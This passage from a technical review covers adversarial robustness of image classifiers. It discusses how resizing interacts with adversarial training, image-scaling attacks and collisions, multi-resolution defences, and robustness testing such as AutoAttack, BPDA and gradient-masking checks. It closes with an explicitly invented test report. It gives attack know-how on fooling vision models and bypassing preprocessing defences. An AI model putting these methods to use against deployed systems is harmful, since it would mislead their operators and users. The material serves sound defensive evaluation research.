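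IRAD works very well against an attacker who doesn't know it is there. It took 0.68 milliseconds per image, and the version trained on attacks against a ResNet-18 worked equally well when placed before other networks. But most of the benefit seems to come from removing noise, not from resampling. Accuracy under the same kind of attack was still 84.6% without SampleNet, but it was 0.2% when the group trained the first network to enlarge images instead of cleaning attacked ones.

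Gao's team also combined IRAD with DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, and ran AutoAttack against the whole pipeline. Accuracy was 74.1%, compared with zero for IRAD alone and 8.0% for the shortened version of DiffPure they used. The combination took 28 milliseconds per image, about a fifth of the time that full DiffPure needs. The accuracy figure is hard to trust because, as the team warn, measuring DiffPure's robustness would take substantial effort. The two weak defences may be strong together, or AutoAttack may be poor at attacking the combined pipeline.

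### Perturbations built to survive

An attacker can also plan for resizing by using coarse perturbations. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) makes these with an image generator, whose output is naturally smooth from pixel to pixel. It optimises the perturbations, which are mostly low-frequency, over random resizes, interpolation methods and crops.

The attack transfers well to models that weren't used to create it. With one ordinary surrogate, it succeeded 70.8% of the time on average against five kinds of defence, including adversarially trained networks and a diffusion purifier. The best earlier attack averaged 47.9%. Part of the attack's strength came from allowing for random resizes and crops, which raised its average success rate on undefended networks from 81.9% to 89.9%. Much of the rest presumably came from the smoothness of the perturbation, which Shaar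 and colleagues argue also makes it hard for a purifier to distinguish from the picture.

But coarse changes are easier to see. The attack had a large budget of 16/255, which it could exceed at a penalty. When eight people judged the images one at a time, they took only 19% of the attacked images for originals, compared with 91.5% of the clean ones. Resizing and purification may still force an attacker to make changes that a person would notice, which helps if someone looks at the images.

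## What resizing does to an adversarially trained model

Most of the resizing experiments described so far used networks without adversarial training, so they don't show whether resizing undoes that training. It could do so if the model runs at a different resolution from the one used in training, if the attacker alters the full-size picture before the software shrinks it, or if the deployed software uses a different resizing method.

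### Running the model at another resolution

Singh and colleagues trained networks on images of 224 by 224 pixels and tested them at sizes from 192 to 384 pixels without retraining. The attacker changed the pixels after resizing, at whatever size the network received. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 89 million weights trained at a budget of 4/255, under AutoAttack:

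| Attack budget | 192 pixels | 224 (training size) | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At the perturbation budget used in training, reducing the image size to 192 pixels lowered robust accuracy by about 3 points, and increasing it to 256 raised robust accuracy by 1.2. The other seven networks in this test also did best at 256 or 288 pixels, with gains of 0.2 to 2.2 points.

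Most of the gain comes from better recognition, since resistance to the attack barely changes with image size. At 4/255, the attack left 74% of ConvNeXt-B's correct answers intact at 224 pixels, 75% at 256 and 73% at 320. A larger size probably helps recognition because training uses enlarged random crops, which make objects look bigger than they do in test images.

A larger image also gives the attacker more pixel values to change. An image of 320 by 320 pixels has about twice as many as one of 224 by 224. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attacker's advantage outweighs the improvement in recognition, and robust accuracy is 2.5 points lower at 320 pixels than at the training size.

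A modest change of resolution does little harm to the learned defence. Shrinking images much further could do more harm, but Singh's group tested nothing below 192 pixels. Running a convolutional network at 256 pixels instead of 224 takes about 30% more computation per image.

### Robustness and input size

A separate question is whether large images are easier to attack even when the network was trained on images of that size. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained separate networks at each size. They then looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled each network, and recorded how large a mean squared change was enough to fool it on 90% of the images. The table converts their results for photographs of vegetable seeds into typical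 changes per pixel value, in brightness levels out of 255:

| Adversarially trained network | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-Small | 6.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The larger the image, the less each pixel had to change to fool the network, but adversarial training still helped. On all three datasets, the most robust network at each size was adversarially trained, with one exception at 400 pixels.

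The trend depends on how one measures a perturbation. For ResNet-50, the change per value fell by more than half between 64 and 400 pixels, but the total ℓ2 length rose from 1.7 to 4.6 because the larger image has 39 times as many values. The training was also unusual because the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified an image. The network therefore trained on images just past the boundary between two classes, rather than on the worst ones within a fixed limit on perturbation size.

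A popular explanation for the trend is geometric. An earlier theorem considers an image with n values and a perturbation with a mean squared change of γ. If the images of a class are spread out, so that their probability density never exceeds U, then the chance that such a perturbation can fool the classifier, or that it errs without one, is at least

1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

If U stays fixed, the formula's value approaches 1 as images grow, for any classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether U stays fixed by estimating how much of the space of possible images each class occupies. That volume shrank at least as fast as e^(−λn), with an average λ for the seed photographs of 0.8 at 32 pixels and 2.9 at 96, so U must grow at least as fast as e^(λn). Since πγ was typically no more than about 0.0003, this growth outweighs the other factor, and the formula gives a number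 below zero, which is uninformative. The theorem therefore doesn't show that large images must be vulnerable, and the design of the networks may be partly responsible for the vulnerability.

### Moving a budget from one grid to another

Training code usually adds the perturbation after resizing, while someone who uploads a photograph changes it before. The resizer's weights determine whether the training covers this attacker. If R is the resize matrix, and the attacker can change each value of the large image by up to ε, then the largest possible change to a value in the small image is

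ε′ = ε · max over i of Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ|

For nearest-neighbour, bilinear and area resizing, the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so ε′ = ε. An attacker who can change each pixel of the large image by up to 8/255 can change each pixel of the small one by at most 8/255, so resizing doesn't undermine the defence of a network trained to resist changes of that size on the small image.

Bicubic resizing, by contrast, can enlarge a perturbation, because it uses some negative weights to keep edges sharp. In a common version, a new pixel that falls midway between old ones has weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 in each direction. Their absolute values add up to 1.25, or about 1.56 over both directions. By brightening the pixels with positive weights and darkening those with negative ones, an attacker can turn a perturbation of 8/255 on the large image into one of 12.5/255 on the small one. A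 trainer who has to use bicubic resizing should calculate this factor and consider raising the perturbation limit used in training to match.

Wide resizing filters limit what an attacker can do to the resized image. When Pillow's bilinear filter halves an image, each new pixel draws on four old ones along each axis, with weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and neighbouring new pixels share some of them. Changing a shared pixel moves both neighbours in the same direction, which makes it harder to move them in opposite directions. With a budget of 8/255 on the original image, the attacker can produce a one-pixel checkerboard of only 2/255 on the small one. Ordinary adversarial training prepares the network for checkerboards of 8/255, and may lose some clean accuracy by teaching it to resist perturbations that this attacker cannot make.

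Under an ℓ2 budget, the effect of shrinking an image depends on the resizing method. Averaging blocks of k by k pixels divides the ℓ2 length of a perturbation by at least k, so a network that resists perturbations of length up to 1 on the small image resists perturbations of length up to at least 3 on an image three times as wide and tall. With nearest-neighbour sampling, the attacker can put the whole perturbation into the pixels that are kept, so resizing doesn't reduce its length.

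Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, used this weakness to attack models that return only a label. Such attacks test random noise to find a promising direction in which to change the image. Random noise on a large image mostly lands on pixels that the resizer ignores, so Gao and colleagues drew noise for the small image and calculated the changes to the large image that would produce it after resizing. With the same number of queries, their attack needed a smaller perturbation than one aimed at the model alone. It also worked on a commercial image-analysis service.

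These results concern the size of the perturbation. It is hard to find published measurements of an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy against an attacker who perturbs the full-size image, so a trainer who expects such attacks should measure it.

### Image-scaling attacks

The budget calculation assumes that the attacker keeps every pixel change small. An image-scaling attack drops that restriction. The attacker starts with a large source image S and a small target image T of another class, and solves

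min over Δ of ‖Δ‖₂², subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ a small tolerance

The result looks like S but shrinks to T. A pixel in the small image can change from black to white, a change of 255/255, which is far more than the 8/255 a network might be trained to withstand. Quiring, Klein and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that the attacker needs no knowledge of the network. He needs only the resizing method and the target size, and can work out both by submitting test images. He can also use the attack on training data to hide a pattern that appears only after resizing.

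The attack works when few of the original pixels affect the result. If an image shrinks by a factor of β in each direction, and the filter is σ pixels wide, at most σ²/β² of the pixels count. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries to find the filter widths. Shrinking an image to a fifth of its width then gives these upper limits:

| Method | OpenCV and TensorFlow | Pillow |
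|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 4% | 4% |
| Bilinear | 16% | 100% |
| Bicubic | 64% | 100% |
| Area averaging | 100% | 100% |

They then attacked VGG19, an older ImageNet network. For almost every combination of library and method, the network gave the shrunken image the intended label every time. The lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear filter. In a user study, most of the 36 participants did not notice the attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow once the image shrank by more than a factor of five, but they always noticed the attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic filters.

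Some traces of the attack remain in the small image even with area averaging or one of Pillow's wide filters. They no longer produced the attacker's label, but they sometimes made VGG19 misclassify the image.

Adversarial training might help with these traces. If an attacker changes one pixel in every 5 by 5 block from black to white, averaging each block reduces the change to about 10/255, just over a perturbation budget of 8/255. With 6 by 6 blocks, the change is about 7/255, which is within the budget. Combining adversarial training with averaging is worth testing because averaging can reduce a huge change to a size the network has learned to resist.

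Quiring and colleagues also propose repairing the image before resizing. Their filter replaces each pixel that the resizer will use with the median of the pixels in a surrounding window that the resizer won't use. To control the median, an attacker has to change about half of the pixels in the window, and changes that large are easy to see. A faster version uses a random neighbour instead of the median, but lowers image quality somewhat.

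The median filter stops image-scaling attacks, but it doesn't stop an attacker from combining the resizer with small adversarial perturbations. Gao and colleagues bypassed it and three methods of detecting scaling attacks. The median at first slowed their search. If three pixels have values of 1, 2 and 3, raising the middle one to 3 raises the median to 3, but raising it further changes nothing, so the search keeps enlarging the perturbation for no benefit. They solved this by estimating gradients with a weighted average instead of the median. Of the five defences they tried, only the random filter remained effective.

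### Changes that disappear in the resize

Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed pairs of images that show the opposite problem. People can see the difference between the two images in a pair, but that difference never reaches the network.

In the simplest case, adding 40 brightness levels to every other column and subtracting 40 from the rest leaves every 2-by-2 average unchanged, because the changes cancel as they do for the one-pixel checkerboard. Real filters are more complicated, but the software stores their weights as whole numbers, so Cakiroglu and colleagues could search for whole-number patterns that the filter maps to exactly zero. They multiplied such a pattern to make it visible and repeated it across rows to draw something that changed the correct answer. Exact arithmetic was necessary, since none of the 72 patterns they calculated with fractions and then rounded worked, and about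 1% of the output values still differed.

Area averaging, the standard repair for scaling attacks, doesn't stop different images from becoming identical when resized. The group found exact collisions for the equivalent filter in Pillow at every reduction factor they managed to reconstruct. Adversarial training cannot help either, because no network can give different answers to identical inputs. If a network is shown one image from each pair and must choose between two opposite answers, it is right exactly half the time on average. The only remedy is to give the network more detail from the original picture, for example a crop at higher resolution.

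### A different resizing method

Software often resizes images differently in training and in use, for example because a phone cannot run the library that the trainer used. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* tested whether adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to this. It took published ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with various ℓ∞ budgets and prepared the test images with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing from both Pillow and OpenCV. The accuracies are for images without any attack:

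| Training budget | Best of six methods | Worst of six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 75.6% | 70.6% | 5.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 73.4% | 71.0% | 2.3 |
| 2/255 | 68.8% | 67.4% | 1.4 |
| 4/255 | 63.1% | 61.5% | 1.6 |
| 8/255 | 53.5% | 52.5% | 1.0 |

Adversarial training made the results more consistent across resizing methods, but mostly by lowering the good ones. Only the network trained with a tiny budget of 0.5/255 beat the ordinary network's worst result, by 0.4 points. The ordinary network was far more accurate with its worst resizing method than the 4/255 network was with its best.

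*SysNoise* (2023), a larger benchmark of such mismatches, reached the opposite conclusion. In its tests, differences in resizing and in JPEG decoding hurt two adversarially trained convolutional networks, one of them a ResNet-50, more than they hurt ordinary networks.

The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. *SysNoise* prepared its training images with DALI, Nvidia's image-loading library, and measured how much accuracy fell under other software. The 2021 results also include accuracies with DALI. Switching from DALI to the six other methods lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points for the ordinary network, 1.7 for the 4/255 network and 1.8 for the 8/255 network, so adversarial training made almost no difference by this measure.

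Neither comparison included attacked images, so neither measured how much robust accuracy a network loses when the resizing method changes. Some loss is likely because the two methods produce slightly different images, especially around edges, and the attacker's perturbation adds to that difference. The combined change can exceed the budget used in training.

Mixing resizing methods during training is a much better remedy for the mismatch itself. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with a randomly chosen method for each image scored between 75.8% and 76.4% on all six methods. One trained only with Pillow's bilinear filter scored between 72.1% and 76.6%. Mixing therefore raised the lowest score by 3.7 points and reduced the highest by only 0.2. Adversarial training can also mix methods if the trainer chooses one for each image and then attacks the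 resized image, though neither study tried this.

### Putting the resize into the training loop

A trainer who knows that attackers will alter full-size pictures can also perturb the full-size pictures during training. The PGD loop stays the same, except that the random start, the steps and the budget apply to the full-size pixels. Before each pass through the network, the code resizes the perturbed picture with the same method and settings as the deployed software. It then backpropagates the loss through both the network and the resizer.

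Pillow and OpenCV don't supply gradients, but the trainer can calculate them. As Quiring and colleagues explain, common libraries resize in one direction and then in the other, so for each colour channel the small image is D = A·S·B, where S is the large image and A and B are fixed matrices. If G is the gradient with respect to the small image, the gradient with respect to the large one is

∇_S L = Aᵀ · G · Bᵀ

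The trainer should check that this matrix version produces the same pictures as the deployed library, apart from rounding. A resizer with the same name but a different filter would make the attack change the wrong pixels. The number of passes through the network stays the same, but a 672 by 672 picture has nine times as many values to store and update as a 224 by 224 one.

Backpropagating through the resizer isn't always worthwhile. With area averaging over non-overlapping blocks and an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can produce the same changes to the resized image whether they perturb it before or after resizing, so ordinary adversarial training already covers those changes. Backpropagating through the resizer is more useful with bicubic filters, which can enlarge a perturbation, with wide filters, which rule out many perturbations, and with ℓ2 budgets.

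If the deployed model has to handle images of several sizes, the trainer can pick a size at random for each batch and run the attack at that size. Results from Singh's group suggest that this would add little robustness at sizes close to the training size. It makes more sense for a model that has to handle both thumbnails and large photographs, because there is little evidence that robustness carries over between sizes that far apart.

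### Multi-resolution defences

Another approach gives the network several resolutions of the same image at once. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) shrink each CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarge the copies back to 32, and stack them with the original. They also add noise and random shifts to each copy. Fine perturbations mostly vanish from the small copies, so an attacker should need changes that work at every scale.

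Their network also makes predictions from many of its internal layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. The rule adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the middle or third-highest score for each class instead of the average. Without adversarial training, they reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. With a little adversarial training, they reported 78% and 51%, which would have been records.

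Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the version without adversarial training from its published code and attacked 100 images from each data set:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
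| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax and the random noise masked the defence's gradients by making the loss so jagged that gradient attacks got stuck. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average gave the attackers a smoother surrogate, and perturbations computed on it also fooled the real model.

The first version of this evaluation reported accuracy near zero because of a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) identified the bug, and the table shows the corrected results. Fort also measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model that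 combined all 54 layers, though he called the figure preliminary.

He also objects that some successful attacks on this model change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people chose the attacker's label, mistaking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Two hand-picked images are not enough to establish how common this is. In the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, some, but not all, of the perturbations resembled the new class.

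Using several resolutions seems to give a network some robustness, but far less than adversarial training does. We still don't know whether it adds anything to adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues could not attack Fort and Lakshminarayanan's adversarially trained models because they had not been released. The 78% and 51% figures come from the same kind of AutoAttack test that overstated the accuracy of the version without adversarial training by 50 points on CIFAR-10.

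## Testing whether the trained model is robust

No list of failed attacks proves that a model is robust, so testers run several attacks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. They should attack the whole system as it will run, including any purifier or random step, and assume that the attacker knows how it works.

### PGD with many steps and restarts

The serious test that needs the least compute is PGD with far more steps than training used, for example 100 steps from each of five random starting points. This takes 500 pairs of forward and backward passes per image. An image counts as correctly classified only if all five runs fail to make the model misclassify it. The test also detects catastrophic overfitting, which testing with FGSM misses.

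The tester should then vary the number of attack steps and the perturbation budget. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* tested a ResNet-18 with 1 to 200 steps and with budgets from 2/255 to 64/255. Accuracy fell as either increased, which is the normal pattern. If accuracy is still dropping at the highest number of steps, the attack needs more steps.

A curve that levels off can still be misleading. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that for most step sizes, PGD's loss stops rising after a few steps, often below the level a better attack reaches. Croce and Hein blamed the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

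PGD can fail when it uses cross-entropy loss on an extremely confident network. The network converts its score for each class into a probability, and the gradient shrinks as the probability of the wrong classes falls. If the correct class leads by 5 points in a two-class network, the wrong class has a probability of 0.7%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the network's answers, but it lowers that probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so PGD stops changing the image. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network with this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work.

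### AutoAttack

To avoid such failures without tuning each test by hand, Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** takes 100 steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.
- **APGD with the DLR loss** replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of score differences. It runs once for each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
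- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget. It also tries nine wrong classes.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so it can succeed where useless gradients stop the other three.

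In its basic form, the DLR loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the loss, which removes the confidence problem. AutoAttack uses a slightly different formula so that the attack targets one chosen class.

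An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. These are some of Croce and Hein's results, with the accuracy that each network's developers had reported in the last column:

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
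| Adversarially trained, ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| Overconfident network, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Network with masked gradients, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

Square Attack uses the least information and, as expected, does the least damage on the first two networks. On the last network, however, it does the most damage, and FAB fails on every image.

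Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, the measured accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. If every attack fails on an image, testing that image takes at least 1,900 pairs of forward and backward passes plus 5,000 queries, so testers often use only 1,000 ImageNet images. At an accuracy near 50%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way.

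Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. *Auto-ART* lists a later attack that lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can cause gradient masking. A defence can include a step with no useful derivative, make the gradient random, or pass the image through so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Training can also cause masking that nobody intended.

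Three results should make a tester suspicious:

- **FGSM does more damage than PGD.** A many-step attack with full access should do at least as well as a single step, so PGD has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.** The white-box attacker has all the black-box attacker's information and more, so his attack must be using it badly.
- **Accuracy stays above zero at an unlimited budget.** An attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can replace a cat with a picture of a dog. If PGD still fails on some images, the fault lies with the attack.

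According to Athalye and colleagues, a model's gradients may also be obfuscated if a larger perturbation budget doesn't make the attack more successful, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.

The black-box comparison needs a threshold, because small differences can arise by chance. In their study of TRADES, Li and colleagues suspected masking when accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The difference was 16.5 points in their failed run and almost zero in the normal one.

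They also measured how much more the loss could rise from the point where PGD stopped, if the gradient there were accurate. For an ℓ∞ budget this measure, called FOSC, is

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (xₖ − x)·g

where x is the original image, xₖ the attacked one and g the input gradient at xₖ. Suppose one pixel has a gradient of 0.1 per brightness level and a budget of 8 levels. If PGD has raised it by 2, the pixel adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the FOSC. If PGD has raised it by the full 8, it adds nothing. A high value therefore means that the attack hasn't converged. FOSC rose sharply when training failed, and some runs later recovered without help. Li and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC passes a threshold.

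Gradient-free attacks are also a useful check outside deep learning. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries, on an older family of classifiers. PGD was more effective than SPSA against every type except one, so the paper reports that this type has masked gradients.

Passing these checks doesn't rule out masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues studied a defence that had shown none of the five signs. The defence adds random noise inside the network. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, with and without the noise. Under ten-step PGD, the noise seemed to raise accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, as in EOT, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%. This was lower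 than the 50.9% without the noise, so the defence had made the network less robust.

### Approximating gradients that don't exist

Against a defence with a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding, testers use BPDA, which needs a differentiable stand-in for that step on the backward pass. If a filter g changes the image only slightly, the simplest approximation is to leave the image unchanged:

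∇ₓL(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇_zL(f(z)), evaluated at z = g(x)

The tester filters the image, backpropagates the loss through the network to the filtered image, and applies the resulting gradient to the unfiltered image. The forward pass has to use the real filter. Athalye and colleagues found that approximating the filter in the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack much weaker against one defence and useless against another.

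Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to break thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros showing which thresholds it exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so a small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the encoding and the derivative is zero. To compute gradients on the backward pass, they replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp.

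The encoding's developers had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. BPDA reduced the first figure to 0% and the second to 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust, probably because it had trained on attacks that were too weak. The developers' own results had shown a sign of trouble, since adversarial images transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack lowered it only to 80%.

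Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, including thermometer encoding. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and their reported accuracies held up.

Later that year, Athalye and Carlini reduced two more defences to 0% accuracy on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. One of them, Pixel Deflection, replaces random pixels with their neighbours and then removes the resulting noise. Athalye and Carlini used BPDA for the replacement step. The other defence puts a differentiable denoising network in front of the classifier, so ordinary PGD through both networks was enough. Its developers had tested it only against attackers who didn't know it was there, a test that Athalye and Carlini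 call "not useful" because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present.

BPDA still changes rankings. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, leads RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Under APGD with BPDA, its listed accuracy falls to 73.10%, just behind Bartoldson's network. Its CIFAR-100 result drops similarly, from 44.78% to 42.25%. A buyer should therefore check the leaderboard's column for the best known robust accuracy as well as the AutoAttack score.

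Diffusion purifiers need similarly careful testing. *Auto-ART* cites work from 2025 in which their robustness collapsed, even with majority voting, once testers computed the gradients correctly and drew enough random samples.

Designing an attack for a particular defence takes expertise, but AI agents can do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that attacked defences using the defences' own code. The best combination of agents broke 87% of simplified, exercise-style defences and 37% of real ones. The agents used 2025 models, so newer ones would probably do better. An agent's failure to break a defence is still only weak evidence that the defence works.

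### Auditing with planted training images

A robust accuracy of 50% doesn't say how close the network is to changing its answer on its most fragile images. In November 2026, Jung and Szyller proposed examining those images by planting wrong labels in the training data. On CIFAR-10, the audit works as follows:

1. Train a reference network adversarially on the unmodified data.
2. For each training image that it classifies correctly, find the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score. The margin m is the correct class's score minus the runner-up's.
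3. Estimate how small an attack could make the margin, using m − ε‖∇ₓm‖₁.
4. Choose the 500 images with the lowest estimates, 1% of the training set, and replace their labels with the runner-up class.
5. Train a new network adversarially on the modified data.
6. Find the planted images to which the new network gives the wrong, planted label. Attack each with 20 steps of PGD aimed at its true label.

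The table's last two columns give the share of planted labels the network learned and how many of those images the attack returned to their true class with a perturbation of at most 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more emphasis on misclassified images.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Attack success, ordinary test images | Planted labels learned | Returned to true class |
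|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

With PGD training, 61% of the learned labels already flipped back at a perturbation of 4/255. Jung and Szyller conclude that the audit finds weaknesses that ordinary testing misses, and that it distinguishes between defences with similar robust accuracy.

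The gap between 91.1% and 36.8% is not very alarming, because pushing a mislabelled image back to the class it actually resembles, as the audit does, should be easier than pushing a correctly classified image into a wrong class, as the ordinary attack does. A control test by Jung and Szyller supports this. They picked 500 similar training images and left their labels unchanged. The network still gave 23.8% of them the runner-up label, and the attack returned 99.2% of those to the true class, with smaller perturbations on average than the planted images needed.

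The differences between defences may also depend on how firmly each network learned the wrong labels. When Jung and Szyller put ten copies of each planted image in the training set instead of one, the network learned 60% of the wrong labels instead of 25%, but the share of those learned labels it could be pushed back from fell from 66% to 36%. Measured against all 500 planted images, the network was pushed back on 61% with PGD training, 71% with MART and 63% with TRADES, a much smaller spread than in the last column. The audit is good at finding images close to a boundary between classes, but its main figure is not a substitute for robust accuracy.

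It worked less well on ImageNet, where a PGD-trained network learned 15% of the planted labels and networks trained with MART and TRADES learned 2% to 3%.

Choosing the CIFAR-10 images took 26 seconds and attacking them took 36 seconds. Training the reference network takes much longer, because it needs a full run of PGD training, or about 82 minutes. The audited network needs another run of the same length, which is extra work only if the trainer doesn't intend to deploy that network. Deploying it means accepting lower clean accuracy, which was 81.2% with the planted labels and 84.2% without them. A buyer cannot run this audit on a finished model, because the labels have to be planted before training.

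### A test report for two invented models

The models and all the figures in this report are invented. Models A and B are ImageNet classifiers of the same design. Both take images of 224 by 224 pixels and were trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The tester used 5,000 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. For the last test, the attacker altered images of 448 by 448 pixels, which each model's own software then shrank to 224 by 224. Model A's software uses Pillow's wide bilinear filter, and model B's uses a narrow bicubic filter.

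| Test (invented results) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.8% | 77.9% |
| Clean accuracy of the same design after ordinary training | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts, 4/255 | 52.6% | 52.9% |
| Square Attack alone, 4/255 | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| PGD, unlimited budget | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Low-frequency PGD, 4/255 | 59.2% | 54.6% |
| High-frequency PGD, 4/255 | 60.7% | 71.3% |
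| Low-frequency PGD, 8/255 | 38.4% | 27.1% |
| Attack before resizing, 4/255 | 54.3% | 43.5% |

The second line is included because, as Bunzel argues, a robust model's clean accuracy means little without an ordinary model for comparison. Adversarial training lowers model A's clean accuracy by 7.2 points and model B's by 5.1. Both models do somewhat better than the 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison, which averaged 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% AutoAttack accuracy.

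The results show no sign of gradient masking. Square Attack lowers accuracy less than PGD does, and accuracy falls to zero when the perturbation budget is unlimited. Attacks restricted to some frequencies also lower accuracy less than unrestricted PGD at the same budget, as expected.

The equal AutoAttack scores mean that the models are about equally robust to an attacker who can change the exact pixels entering the network by up to 4/255. Model B's 71.3% score against high-frequency attacks adds little protection, because an attacker who knows the model will use low frequencies instead. Model B loses more accuracy when coarse changes exceed the training budget, so model A is safer for a buyer who expects such changes.

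The last line matters most for a website that accepts pictures from strangers, and model A scores 10.8 points higher on it, probably because of the resizing software. Model B's bicubic filter can enlarge a perturbation of 4/255 to up to 6.25/255, while model A's filter can't enlarge it. The buyer should ask the seller of model B to switch to a wide bilinear filter and repeat the tests, including clean accuracy. If model B then scores about 50% or more on the last line and keeps its clean accuracy, it will make 21 fewer errors than model A per 1,000 ordinary pictures, and the choice will depend on how common attacks are.
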